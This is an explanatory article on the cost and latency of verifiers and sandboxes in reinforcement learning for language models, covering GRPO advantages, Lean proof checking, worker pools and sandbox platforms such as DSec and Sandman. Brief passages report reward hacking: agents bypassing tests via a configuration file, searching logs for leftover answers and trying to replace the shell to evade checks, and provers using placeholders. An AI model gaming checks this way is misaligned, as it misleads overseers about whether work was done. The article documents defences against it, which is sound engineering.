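# The cost and latency of running tests, simulators and proof checkers inside reinforcement learning

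## What a verifier does inside a training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and adjusting it according to how each attempt turned out. A language model's attempt is text, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a long session of computer commands. Makers of chat assistants usually score this text with a second model trained on human ratings. When a task has a checkable result, a program can score it more directly by executing the code, checking the proof or simulating the design. This program is the *verifier*, and its output for one attempt (pass, fail or a score) is the *verdict*. A reward based on the verdict is a *verifiable reward*. The model being trained is the *policy*, and one complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*.

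*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and recommends execution as the main reward for most tasks where the code can run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of the model's reasoning training because they had led to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task. Rewards from executing the code are harder to exploit, but the code has to run once for every rollout, and a training run contains a great many rollouts.

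### One training step

A step begins when the training system sends a batch of prompts to the generator, a group of GPUs that run the policy to produce text. The policy writes several rollouts for each prompt, commonly 8 or 16 according to *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026). The generator samples words at random from the policy's probabilities, so the rollouts differ, and some may succeed where others fail. The verifier returns a verdict on each rollout. A second group of GPUs, the trainer, uses the verdicts to adjust the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and sends the new weights to the generator for the next step.

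DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so 512 rollouts needed a verdict at each step, or about 5.3 million over the whole run. Many of these verdicts took little compute, because for a mathematics problem the verifier only compares the final answer with the known one. For competition programming, DeepSeek-AI ran the policy's code against test cases.

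The method that turns verdicts into adjustments is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The score, which is called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts in a group of eight pass and receive reward 1, and the other four fail and receive 0, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. This standard deviation divides the sum of squared distances by eight, as *MedLoc-R1* (2026), which applies GRPO to medical images, does. Dividing by seven would give advantages of about +0.94 and −0.94.

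| Passes in eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

The trainer then raises the probability of text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. In each update, GRPO limits the credit the policy can gain from moving far from the version that generated the rollouts.

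Because each rollout is scored relative to its group, one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, but the verifier rejects one of them because its check timed out. The rejected rollout gets an advantage of −0.77 instead of +1, the other three correct rollouts get more credit than they should, and the four real failures are penalized less than they should be. If the verifier rejects the only correct rollout in a group, every rollout gets the same reward and the group provides no learning signal.

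Many verdicts have no effect on the weights, because every advantage in a group is zero when all its rollouts pass or all fail. The verifier still has to check each of those rollouts. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model on real software repositories with eight rollouts per task. In one run, groups with identical verdicts made up 44.7% of all groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last, because the policy had learned to solve more of the tasks in all eight rollouts.

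### Test suites, proof checkers and simulators

A test suite is a list of inputs with the results that a correct program must produce. If the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, one test may call it on 3, 1, 2 and expect 2, and another may call it on 4, 1, 2, 3 and expect 2.5. A function that doesn't sort its input will fail the first. Tests run on CPUs and need a GPU only if the program under test does. Because nobody has read the code beforehand, each run takes place in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine. Masud and colleagues class short programs as cheap to check and repository tasks as expensive. In a repository task, the policy must repair a fault in an existing project, so the sandbox must contain the whole project and its dependencies. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) by default gave each sandbox of this kind two virtual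 processor cores and 8 GiB of memory, on servers without GPUs.

A proof checker reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Lean is the checker that most work on language models uses. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that gives a real number *x* with 3/2/3 = *x*/10 and asks for a proof that *x* = 5. The paper prints an attempt that first establishes that 3/2/3 = 1/2, which looks right, and then tries to substitute this into the given equation. Lean stops there with an error because it finds no matching expression to replace. Probably the attempt did not declare its numbers as real, so Lean treated them as whole numbers, which count as different objects. Lean therefore rejects the attempt, though a human marker might have accepted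 it.

Lean also runs on CPUs. Milikic and colleagues checked 1,024 candidate proofs per training step with 64 Lean processes running in parallel. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, reports that a typical check takes well under a second, so the load comes from the number of proofs that arrive at once and from the few slow ones. The service's verifier also has to reject proofs that Lean would accept even though they contain a placeholder in place of an argument or prove a reworded, easier theorem. If such proofs earned reward, the policy would soon produce mostly proofs of this kind.

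A simulator computes how a design would behave. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a policy writes programs that construct machines, such as catapults, in the physics game *Besiege*. The game engine builds the machine, lets it settle under gravity, switches on its powered parts and records what happens. A machine with badly attached parts gets zero, while a valid one gets a score based on how far and how high the boulder flew, with constraints against simply rolling or carrying it. GRPO uses the same formula for this graded score.

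Simulators run on more varied hardware. Physics engines for robot training traditionally ran on CPUs while the neural network ran on a GPU, and transferring data between the two was slow (*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, 2025). Newer engines run entirely on the GPU, which is much faster, but the simulation may then need the same scarce chips as the policy.

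### Tool calls and the final check

In the catapult example, the policy writes one program and the simulator scores it once. A coding agent instead reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the output over dozens of turns before it declares itself finished. Each of these actions is a tool call that runs in a sandbox. The policy may well run some tests itself, but their output only becomes part of the text it reads next and has no direct effect on the reward.

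The reward comes from a separate check at the end. In the system of Yan and colleagues, the training program extracts the agent's changes when the agent stops, applies them to an untouched copy of the project in a second sandbox, restores the official tests and runs them there. The check is separate because an earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and the system now discards changes to such files before grading. Provers also separate the search from the final check. *Aristotle* (2025), a system for olympiad-level mathematics, applies single proof steps in Lean thousands of times during its search. Once it finds a proof, it writes it out as a self-contained file and runs that through Lean afresh.

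Tool calls lengthen the rollout, because the policy cannot write its next turn until the last command has returned. The final check runs after the text is complete, so it delays only the verdict. The number of tool calls also grows as training proceeds. In one run that Chen and colleagues report, it rose from 20 to 51 per rollout. A policy that writes a whole proof or a short program in one go makes no tool calls, so only the final check needs a verifier or a sandbox.

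### Money, delay and engineering effort

Running checks in parallel reduces waiting time but not processor time. Suppose that 512 rollouts each need a ten-second check on one core. The checks would take 85 minutes on a single core and ten seconds on 512 cores. Both use 5,120 core-seconds of processor time, so they cost the same, provided that the cores have other work afterwards. Once every check has its own core, adding more doesn't help, because the batch takes as long as its slowest check, even if that is five minutes.

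The delay matters because GPUs sit idle in the meantime. Yan and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of their training campaigns. In the same campaigns, the trainer spent 65 to 78% of its time waiting for data, though sandboxes and tests caused only part of that wait. At that cost ratio, doubling the sandbox budget pays for itself if it shortens the run by roughly 2 to 4%. Sandboxes can still be a substantial expense. *VenusRL* (2026), which describes another production training system, attributes more than 60% of all non-GPU cost over three months to them.

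Engineering effort is harder to measure, but published accounts suggest it is large. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidate tasks. Simple rules cut these to 22,806, and then the team had to build each remaining project and test its verifier, which removed another 1,125. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the verifier applied the known correct solution wrongly. Yan and colleagues test each task before training by submitting the known solution, which must pass, and an empty one, which must fail. Even in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, the empty solution passed on two tasks. Yan and colleagues also document 41 operational problems with their sandboxes. Chen and colleagues traced many failed runs to sandbox failures, including leftover sandboxes that used up the team's quota and an account that had run out of credit.

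### Synchronous and asynchronous training

How much a slow check delays training depends on whether other work can continue while it runs. In *synchronous* training, little else can. GRPO's derivation assumes that the current policy generated the rollouts it learns from, so the generator finishes its batch, the verifier scores all of it, and the trainer updates the weights before the generator starts again. One late verdict therefore holds up the whole loop. *RollPacker* (2025), a system for speeding up synchronous training, reports code that runs for a long time and delays the whole scoring stage, yet earns zero reward.

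In *asynchronous* training, the generator keeps producing rollouts while the trainer works through groups that the verifier has already checked. The trainer therefore learns from text that a slightly older policy wrote. *Laminar* (2025) measures this staleness in model versions. For example, a rollout that starts under version 12 and finishes when the trainer has reached version 14 has a staleness of 2. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that staleness also grows while the finished rollout waits to be used. A slow final check must also add to it. Developers usually set a limit on staleness. Du and colleagues allowed one version, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16.

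The evidence on how much harm staleness does is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the largest safe learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls roughly in proportion as the interval between weight transfers grows, so runs with long intervals must learn in smaller steps or risk collapse. *DORA* (2026) reports more reassuring results. In its logs, fresh rollouts passed 58.9% of the time and rollouts one version old 55.6%, but the gap vanished between problems of equal difficulty. The stale rollouts had passed less often because hard problems take longer to write out and so finish late. This comparison covers only the quality of stale rollouts, and one that is as good as a fresh rollout can still push a changed policy in a slightly wrong direction. Small amounts of staleness look tolerable, but it is less clear that large amounts are.

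Asynchronous training can be considerably faster. In 7.5 hours, Du and colleagues completed three synchronous steps and seven asynchronous ones. After correcting for the difference in GPU speed between the two runs, they estimate that a synchronous step takes 1.9 hours and an asynchronous step takes 1.0.

Slow checks reduce throughput even when training is asynchronous. The Amazon trainer that spent 65 to 78% of its time waiting was asynchronous. Such a system limits how many rollouts can be in progress at once, and a rollout waiting for a sandbox counts toward that limit, so fewer finished rollouts reach the trainer per hour.

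## How much of a training step verification takes

Faster checks shorten training only if the rest of the system was waiting for them. In synchronous training, the time for one step is

step time = generation + exposed verification + update

*Exposed verification time* is the part of verification that lengthens a training step because it doesn't overlap with other work. If the generator finishes the whole batch before the first check starts, all of the verification time is exposed. If each check starts as soon as its rollout ends, most of the checking can happen while the policy is still generating other rollouts. In asynchronous training, generation and updates overlap too, so the step time depends on the slowest of generation, verification and updating rather than on the sum of the three.

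### The time to score a batch

A verifier usually runs as a pool of workers, which are identical processes that handle one check at a time. Let W be the number of workers and let the total work be the summed duration of all the checks. Scoring a batch then takes at least

max(total work / W, longest check)

because W workers cannot do more than W seconds of work per second, and they cannot split a check between them. If the workers draw checks from a single queue, scoring takes at most about

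total work / W + longest check

No worker is idle while a check is waiting, so the last check to finish starts no later than time total work / W. It then runs for at most as long as the longest check.

Suppose 64 workers have to run 1,024 checks. Of these, 983 take two seconds each, and the other 41 run into a 60-second *timeout*, the limit after which the system stops an unfinished check and usually returns a fail. The fast checks take 1,966 worker-seconds. The slow ones make up 4% of the batch but take 2,460 worker-seconds, which is 56% of the work. The total is 4,426 worker-seconds, or 69 seconds per worker, so scoring takes between 69 and about 128 seconds.

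The time within this range depends on the order of the checks. If all 41 slow checks start first, the batch takes 70 seconds. If 40 start first and the last one starts after everything else, it runs from 68 to 128 seconds while almost every other worker is idle. A check that holds up a batch like this is a *straggler*. Sorting the queue generally can't prevent stragglers, because the slow checks aren't known beforehand.

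With 128 workers, the average work per worker falls to 35 seconds, but scoring still takes at least 60 seconds because a single slow check takes that long. In the best case, scoring reaches this minimum with about 74 workers, and adding more doesn't make it faster.

Overlapping checks with generation changes the result much more. If the same 1,024 rollouts finish at an even rate over 300 seconds of generation and each check starts immediately, the checks keep about 15 workers busy on average, so the pool of 64 easily keeps up. When the last rollout ends, only the checks in progress remain, and the exposed time is between 2 and 60 seconds.

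The share of a training step spent waiting for verification limits how much a faster verifier can speed up training. Eliminating that wait would make training 1.67 times as fast if it takes up 40% of the step, but only 1.05 times as fast if it takes up 5%.

### Published measurements

Measurements from real training runs range from about 2% to more than 40%, but they don't all measure the same quantity. Both *RollPacker* and Milikic and colleagues report the share of a synchronous step spent on scoring. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the training step of a policy that writes programs with proofs that they are correct. Its verifiers are Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Nagini, a similar checker for Python.

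The other two sources time individual rollouts. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a coding agent works on a repository task and how long the reward evaluation takes afterwards. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) measures the tool calls inside rollouts, which do not include the final check.

| Source | Policy and hardware | Workload | Time spent on checks or tools |
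|---|---|---|---|
| Milikic and colleagues | 8B prover, 8 H100 GPUs, 64 Lean workers | Lean proofs, 1,024 per step | 420 s of a 1,050 s step (40%) |
| *RollPacker* | Qwen2.5-14B, 32 H800 GPUs | Code and mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 13% of the step for code, 5% for mathematics |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 32 A100 GPUs | Dafny programs, up to 20 turns | At most about a sixth of a one-hour step |
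| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, GPUs not given | Repository repairs, up to 150 turns | 41 to 180 s after an average rollout of 2,308 s |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 14B, 2 or 8 A100 GPUs | Command-line tasks, up to 2,048 tokens | Tool calls: 43% of rollout time |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 8 A100 GPUs | Database queries, up to 3,000 tokens | Tool calls: 7% of rollout time |
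| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, rented through a training service | Questions about videos, up to 32,768 tokens | Tool calls: 12% of rollout time |

### The Lean run and its worker pool

The Lean run by Milikic and colleagues spends the largest share of each step on verification, about 40%. In each step, the prover writes eight proofs for each of 128 problems. After generation ends, Lean workers score the proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds each. Generation and the update together take about 630 seconds, and scoring adds 420. One pass through the training problems takes about 170 steps, or 50 hours. The eight GPUs therefore spend about 20 of those hours waiting for Lean, which is roughly 160 of the run's 400 GPU-hours.

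The reason scoring takes so long is less clear. If the workers draw from a single queue and no check runs past 60 seconds, then 420 seconds of scoring requires at least 360 seconds of work per worker, or about 22 seconds per proof. Timeouts add only 34 seconds per worker, because about 3.5% of proofs, or 36 per step, reach the limit. Most of the scoring time would have to come from proofs that finish within the limit, even though the Lean cloud service AXLE reports that a typical check takes well under a second.

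Adding workers helped much less than these assumptions predict. Going from 64 to 96 should cut scoring to 340 seconds or less and raise throughput by at least 23%, but in a separate test, Milikic and colleagues found that it raised throughput by less than 1%. Going from 32 to 64 had added only 15%. They suggest that the slowest checks set the batch time. In the timing model, that can't be right for a single queue with a 60-second limit per check, because scoring takes 420 seconds, seven times as long as the slowest possible check.

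Their explanation could still be right if the pool checks the proofs in smaller groups and waits for the slowest proof in each group before starting the next. When the team compared its pipeline with another Lean server, it submitted proofs in groups of 256 and retried each timed-out proof once. If training worked the same way, a slow proof in each of four consecutive groups could hold up that group for as long as 120 seconds, which is enough to explain the 420. The workers may instead be competing for the same processor cores or memory, which would slow every check as workers are added. The reported numbers fit either explanation. Better scheduling would solve the first problem, but the second would require more machines.

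In either case, the 40% applies to a setup with a small pool of CPUs and eight fast GPUs. Milikic and colleagues used the largest CPU allocation readily available on a shared university cluster. They point out that another prover, Kimina-Prover Preview, used 640 cores for verification during reinforcement learning, and they expect systems of that size to gain less from replacing Lean checks. If a larger pool brought scoring down to the 60-second limit, scoring would take 9% of the step instead of 40%.

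### Long rollouts and slow updates

Verification's share of a training step also depends on how long the rest of the step takes. *RollPacker* measured veRL, the training system that Milikic and colleagues also use, before applying its own improvements. In training on code, running the policy's code in a sandbox took 13% of the step and generation took 66%. In training on mathematics, rule-based scoring of the answers took 5% and generation took 72%. Three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token cap, and in synchronous training every GPU has to wait for them. A few very long responses can therefore reduce verification's share by making the whole step longer.

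In the run of Ma and colleagues, the slow update also reduces verification's share of the step. A step takes about an hour, of which just over half goes to the update and about a third to generation. The remainder, at most about ten minutes, covers the reward computation, including all verifier calls. The update is probably slow partly because the system moves the 35-billion-parameter policy's weights and optimizer data to main memory when the GPUs don't need them. Ten minutes of verification that doesn't overlap with other work would be a sixth of this step, but almost half of a step in the Lean run, where generation and the update take 630 seconds.

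Ma and colleagues conclude that verification is not their bottleneck, partly because verifier calls overlap with generation. The policy can call the verifier during a rollout, and the GPUs can generate text for other rollouts while it waits. Verifier calls have a time limit of 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, and lowering these limits does not shorten a training step. This is good evidence that the slowest calls are not delaying the run. It is weaker evidence about ordinary calls, because a lower limit does not affect checks that finish well within it.

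Rollouts for Zeng and colleagues' coding agent are so long that evaluating the reward adds little to the total time. They compared three sources of reward over 7,680 rollouts: running the tests, and two learned models that judge the code without running it. Running the tests took less time than the slower of the two models, which took 180 seconds, or 7.2% of the time for a rollout and its reward. The distributions of total time are almost the same for all three sources, because slow rollouts that approach the rollout time limit dominate each one.

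These times are per rollout, so they don't show what share of a training step verification takes. Many rollouts run at once, and the figures leave out the update. If each reward evaluation starts when its rollout ends, most evaluations finish while other agents are still working, so the share of the step spent waiting for verification may be even smaller.

### Tool calls and final checks

Kumar and colleagues find that tools take 43% of rollout time, and Zeng and colleagues find that rewards take a few percent, but the two measurements cover different things. Zeng and colleagues include the agent's tool calls in the 2,308 seconds and count only the final check as reward evaluation. A single run could therefore spend 43% of its rollout time on tools and still need very little time for its final checks.

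Rollout length explains part of the difference between Kumar and colleagues' workloads. In the command-line tasks, the median tool call took between 8 and 36 seconds, depending on the policy and task difficulty, and the policy could write at most 2,048 tokens. If each token takes 15 milliseconds, writing a full rollout takes 31 seconds, and a single 20-second command takes up 39% of the total time. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, writing a full rollout takes more than eight minutes, and the same command takes up 4%.

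The source of the delay also differs between tools. In the runs by Kumar and colleagues, a database query took about 57 milliseconds, and the median network round trip alone took 56. Nearly all of the tool time in that workload was therefore network delay, so a faster database would have saved almost nothing. Moving the database next to the training server would have removed most of the delay.

Averages don't show the cases that matter most for a synchronous step. In the command-line tasks, tool calls took more than 92% of rollout time at the 99th percentile. In the database queries, they took 7% on average but 43% at the 95th percentile. In a batch of 512 rollouts, about five are above the 99th percentile. If these are also among the longest rollouts, the whole batch waits for their commands to finish.

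However, a 43% share of rollout time can leave the GPUs idle for less than 43% of the time. Kumar and colleagues treat the GPU capacity assigned to a waiting rollout as idle, but a generator that handles many rollouts together can use that capacity for the others. How much it loses depends on how many rollouts are in progress and whether they wait at the same time. Near the end of a batch, few rollouts are left to use the spare capacity.

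### When verification becomes the bottleneck

In a synchronous system that scores only after generation, verification takes up most of the step when scoring takes longer than generation and the update combined. This is most likely when the policy writes a short answer in one go, each check takes many seconds and the worker pool is small. Even in the Lean run, scoring takes 420 seconds, less than the 630 seconds for generation and the update, but that is still a large enough part of the step to be worth shortening.

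If checks overlap other work, the pool only has to keep up with the arriving rollouts. The number of workers it needs is

rollouts per second × average check time in seconds

The Lean run has 1,024 proofs to check every 630 seconds, or about 1.6 per second. If each proof takes 22 to 26 seconds of a worker's time, as the single-queue calculation implies, 37 to 43 workers would be enough. The existing 64 could therefore keep up in an asynchronous system that checked proofs throughout generation and the update. A synchronous system could hide less of the verification time, because its checks can overlap only with generation. With fewer workers than the formula requires, unchecked rollouts accumulate and verification limits training speed, however well the system overlaps its stages.

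In agent training, slow tool calls can be the bottleneck even when the final check is quick. This is most likely when the policy writes little between commands and the generator has too few other rollouts to work on while it waits. Adding workers for the final check would not help, because the delay comes from the agent's sandboxes.

The bottleneck can also move when developers speed up another part of the system. In the code run that *RollPacker* measured, halving only the generation time would raise the reward stage's share of the step from 13% to 19%. *RollPacker* reports this kind of shift after shortening its rollouts, so it added a separate scheduler for reward computation.

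## Starting and running thousands of sandboxes

A coding agent can't run its first command until it has a working sandbox, and the final check usually needs a second one. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek and Amazon described in detail how they supply these sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the platform DeepSeek uses for its training and evaluation runs. One unit of DSec has about 160 servers, starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and holds about 380,000 at its peak. Yan and colleagues describe Amazon's Sandman, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs.

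The main difficulty is bursts of requests. Three million a day is 35 per second on average, but DSec sometimes has to start more than 5,000 per second, because a single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. One Amazon campaign averaged 1.8 per second and peaked at 132, when two runs started together.

### Finding a server

DSec first checks the caller's permissions. Its scheduler then samples a few suitable servers at random and picks the least loaded. If it always picked the emptiest server in the cluster, thousands of simultaneous requests would go to the same one. The scheduler's information may be slightly out of date, so the chosen server rechecks its capacity and rejects the request if it is full.

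Sandman runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. Shared services must approve each new sandbox, choose a server for it and assign it a network address. These services can fail even when plenty of processors are free. In one campaign, Yan and colleagues attribute 99.5% of failed requests to approval services that did not respond. In another, only 69.5% of attempts obtained a sandbox, mostly because 12 of the 39 runs hit such outages and kept retrying. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts succeeded.

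Individual servers can run short of network addresses. When the team started 1,000 sandboxes at ten per second, Kubernetes placed them on 72 of the 375 available servers. At first, 254 sandboxes failed to get an address, and the slowest 1% took about a minute to start. When the sandboxes were spread over all 375 servers, none failed and the slowest 1% took about eight seconds. The team ran this comparison only once, so other changes in the cluster may explain part of the difference.

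Limiting the rate of requests can get a large batch of sandboxes running sooner. In a burst of 10,000 requests, agent-sandbox, an open-source manager for Kubernetes, delivered 1,124 working sandboxes with its default settings. It delivered 6,459 with retries, and all 10,000 with both retries and a limit on the request rate. That last setup took 547 seconds, while Sandman, which limits the rate by default, delivered all 10,000 in 308 seconds. But in repeated runs with other settings, the two systems' times for full delivery overlapped.

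Sandman's largest deployment reached 11,858 sandboxes at once. Each had only a tenth of a virtual core, 128 MiB of memory and a small image already stored on the servers. Amazon's normal coding sandboxes are much larger, so this peak is good evidence that the request path can handle the load, but weak evidence that the hardware could run as many sandboxes of normal size.

### Fetching and storing images

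A sandbox starts from an *image*, a package that contains the operating system files, the project and its dependencies. In Yan and colleagues' records, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. The compressed images were between 1.3 and 8.4 GB. Slow downloads can also prevent tasks from getting a verdict. In a check of 280 tasks, nine got no verdict because their sandboxes didn't start within the 120-second limit.

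Storing copies on each server works well for Amazon because a run uses only 24 to 88 different images. DeepSeek's workload is more varied, so a server rarely has the right image already. The images and other environment files that DeepSeek used in one week took up more than 130 TB, far more than one server can store, and half of the container images served three sandboxes or fewer within a job.

Programs in a sandbox read only a small part of its image, between 4 and 13% in the samples that Huang and colleagues examined. DSec keeps the images on shared storage and fetches only the parts that a program opens. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as with every image already on the local disk. Downloading full images first took more than an hour.

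DSec also builds each environment from separate layers. The bottom layer contains the operating system files, the next contains the project, and the top layers contain tools such as the agent software. Updating a tool then requires only one new layer. If each environment were a single image, DeepSeek would have to rebuild every image that contains the tool. This saves a lot of work, since the container service used 11,266 base images and 102,171 project layers in one week. Mounting the layers is also faster than unpacking an archive in each sandbox, and cut the time for the same evaluation tasks from 79 minutes to 45.

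### Running without container images

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a private directory on an ordinary Linux server for each sandbox, instead of a container image. This works because most Python projects need no special operating system. Linux presents the directory to the agent's processes as the whole file system. The server unpacks the project and its Python packages into the directory from compressed archives.

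This saves a lot of storage. For SWE-smith, a set of 50,000 repository tasks, the stored environments take up 13.5 GB, about 5% of the 295 GB that container images need. For SWE-bench Verified, they take up 89 GB instead of 605 GB, or 15%. With 128 sandboxes running at once, preparing one took 24 seconds instead of 89. Training worked about equally well. A 3-billion-parameter policy improved from 5.8% to 9.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained with containers improved from 5.2% to 8.6%.

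The time saving nearly disappears on an overloaded server. With 256 sandboxes on one machine, preparation took 116 seconds, compared with 124 for containers, and whole rollouts took longer than with containers, because the sandboxes competed for the disk and processors. Splitting the sandboxes between two machines reduced preparation to 21 seconds.

Grading in SWE-MiniSandbox was also slightly more lenient than in containers. When the team graded the same patches in both systems, SWE-MiniSandbox accepted some that the containers rejected: 7 from one model and 11 from another, out of 500 tasks each. The team had left out some tests that would not run properly and had counted nine tasks with unexplained failures as passed. In training, such false positives would reward wrong repairs. SWE-MiniSandbox also provides weaker isolation than a container, and Yuan and colleagues do not recommend it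 for potentially malicious code.

### Isolation and start time

Containers on one server share its *kernel*, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. This makes them small and quick to start, but a kernel fault affects all of them. In one of DeepSeek's runs, an agent searching every file on the system read a special kernel file, which crashed the kernel. DSec runs its containers inside virtual machines, which have their own kernels, so such a crash should not bring down the whole server.

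gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests to the system. Yan and colleagues do not use it. They note that it only partly supports the network filter that blocks their sandboxes' outgoing traffic, and they have not measured its cost. A *microVM* is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Firecracker, the best-known system of this kind, runs DSec's microVMs. A full virtual machine can run a complete operating system such as Android, which some tasks require.

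The start times in the table are medians that Yan and colleagues measured with one request at a time. The densities are the highest that Huang and colleagues report for one server.

| Type | Isolation | Start time | Sandboxes per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Shared kernel | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 3,200 |
| gVisor | Second kernel in front of the shared one | No measurement | No measurement |
| MicroVM | Own Linux kernel | 0.08 s from a saved state | 800 |
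| Full virtual machine | Own complete operating system | Usually the slowest | Fewest, because of the highest overhead |

The microVM time comes from CubeSandbox, an open-source system that restores a saved microVM instead of booting a new one. Its sandboxes were smaller than the containers, and about a fifth of them needed a second attempt before the first command worked. In a burst of 10,000 requests, CubeSandbox delivered 7,740 usable sandboxes, though Yan and colleagues caution that they may not have set it up well. DeepSeek finds that microVMs start more slowly than containers when there is no saved state to restore.

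MicroVMs also use more memory, partly because each one keeps its own copy of files they all read. DSec lets them share one copy, which reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test.

Weak isolation can also corrupt the reward. Agents in DeepSeek's runs searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to replace the command shell to get around checks. In an early version of Sandman, an unrelated container on the cluster could run commands in sandboxes. If it had reached a grading sandbox, it could have changed the verdict by changing the files there. Each Sandman sandbox now requires its own access token.

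### Running commands

A running sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the policy to write the next action. In two Amazon campaigns, this wait took up 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. The sandbox has to stay open during the wait because later commands depend on the files and processes that earlier ones left behind. In DSec, half of all containers last longer than 17 minutes, and 1% last longer than three hours.

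The delay for each command is small if the system sends it directly. A command that does nothing took a median of 2.0 milliseconds in Sandman, 14.3 in agent-sandbox and 203.5 in OpenSandbox, another open-source manager. Over 150 commands, this adds up to about 0.3, 2 and 31 seconds. These figures come from one run per system with network restrictions turned off, and Yan and colleagues had spent more effort tuning Sandman than on tuning the others.

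Idle sandboxes still occupy memory and reserve processor cores. Sandman reserves the full amount that each sandbox may need, so one of its common server types holds 21 coding sandboxes, although it has enough cores for 46. DSec places far more sandboxes on a server than the server could support if they were all busy, because about 90% of them use at most 5% of the processor time they request. A server with 3,200 containers has an average of about 0.5 GB of memory for each.

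This packing can slow down busy sandboxes. In a DeepSeek test, a chess program took 45% longer per step when other work used half of the server. Giving the program priority and keeping other work off the physical cores it was using reduced the slowdown to 17%. A similar slowdown could make a correct rollout's tests time out.

DSec can also free memory when training stops. DeepSeek's cluster regularly interrupts GPU jobs to make room for others, which can leave thousands of half-finished rollouts waiting in their sandboxes. The training program then signals DSec to pause those sandboxes. For a container, DSec freezes the processes and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves the whole machine's state in a snapshot and shuts it down. The sandbox resumes automatically when the next command arrives. In the newest version, DeepSeek also runs the agent software outside the GPU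 job, so an interruption no longer destroys the agent's progress.

### Grading and prewarming

A grading sandbox must match the conditions in which the team validated the tests. Yan and colleagues ran 500 known correct solutions from SWE-bench Verified under several conditions, and the verdicts on 15 of them differed between conditions. Blocking internet access alone changed the verdict for 11 of these. Sandman therefore checks settings such as network access, memory and time limits before the tests start.

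A service can shorten the wait for a grading sandbox by *prewarming*, which means starting sandboxes before they are needed and handing one over when a rollout ends. Yan and colleagues tested this in three pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run created grading sandboxes on demand and the other took them from a prewarmed pool. The typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs with the pool reserved 2.46 times as many processor hours on average, mostly for sandboxes that stood idle.

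The runs with the pool reached step 24 about 9% sooner. But in two of the three pairs, most of this lead came from the first step, which was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than prewarming could have saved. Later steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average with the pool, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. The experiment doesn't establish that prewarming speeds up training, and Sandman creates sandboxes on demand by default.

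The small effect is plausible because training was asynchronous and most waits overlapped with other work. Yan and colleagues traced which rollout the trainer was waiting for at each moment. Obtaining new grading sandboxes accounted for 4.5 to 6.8% of the trainer's step time, and obtaining sandboxes for the rollouts accounted for at most 0.9%. Running the tests accounted for 8 to 11% with one test suite and 38% with two.

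Prewarming could cost less than it did in this experiment. The pool kept unused sandboxes for 35 minutes. In simulations based on recorded requests, cutting this to five minutes roughly halved the idle time, and a sandbox was still ready for more than 94% of requests. But a pool that is too small causes delays. In another experiment, which limited the pool to 32 sandboxes, half of the gradings waited for a new one, typically for 39 seconds.

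### Cleaning up

Deleting a sandbox takes few resources, but an unused sandbox that isn't deleted takes up memory and makes timeouts more likely. This can happen when a training program's request for a sandbox times out and the program sends a new one. The cluster may still be working on the first request, and it then starts a sandbox that the program no longer needs. In one stress test of an earlier version of Sandman, sandboxes at one point outnumbered the agents available to use them by at least 4,181.

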